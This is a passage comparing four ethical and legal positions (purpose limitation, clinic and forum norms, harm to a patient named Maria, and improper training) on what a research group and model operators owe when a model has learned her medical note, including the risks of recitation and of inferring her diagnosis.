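| The purpose for which the group received the data | Keep the model within research, which does not by itself stop it from reciting the note to an approved researcher | Keep outsiders from testing the model | Do not let an insurer or employer use this model to judge people's health | The research group and anyone who later obtains the model |
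| The norms of the clinic and the forum | Do not complete the note for anyone outside her care or the approved research | Do not reveal that she was in the study, because that is medical information | Do not give her diagnosis to someone like her employer, but do help a person who asks about their own symptoms | The hospital, the group, the company running the model and the user |
| Harm to Maria | Prevent disclosures that could hurt her | Prevent this if membership would reveal something damaging | Do not supply or act on a harmful guess | Whoever could foresee and prevent the harm, including the employer |
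| Training that nobody should have done | Retrain without the note, or delete or withhold the model | The same | None, because another model could make the same inference | The research group and any company that keeps running its model |

All four positions give the group a reason to keep Maria's note from strangers. They differ most on inference. Purpose limitation would stop an employer from using the group's model, but he could instead use a chatbot that had learned about multiple sclerosis from textbooks. Only the norms of the forum and the harm to Maria give that chatbot's operator a reason to limit its answers.

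If Maria had signed a valid consent form, the form, instead of the exemption, would limit the purposes for which her data could be used, and she would have little ground to demand that the group delete a model trained as the form described. The duties based on medical confidentiality and harm would stay the same.
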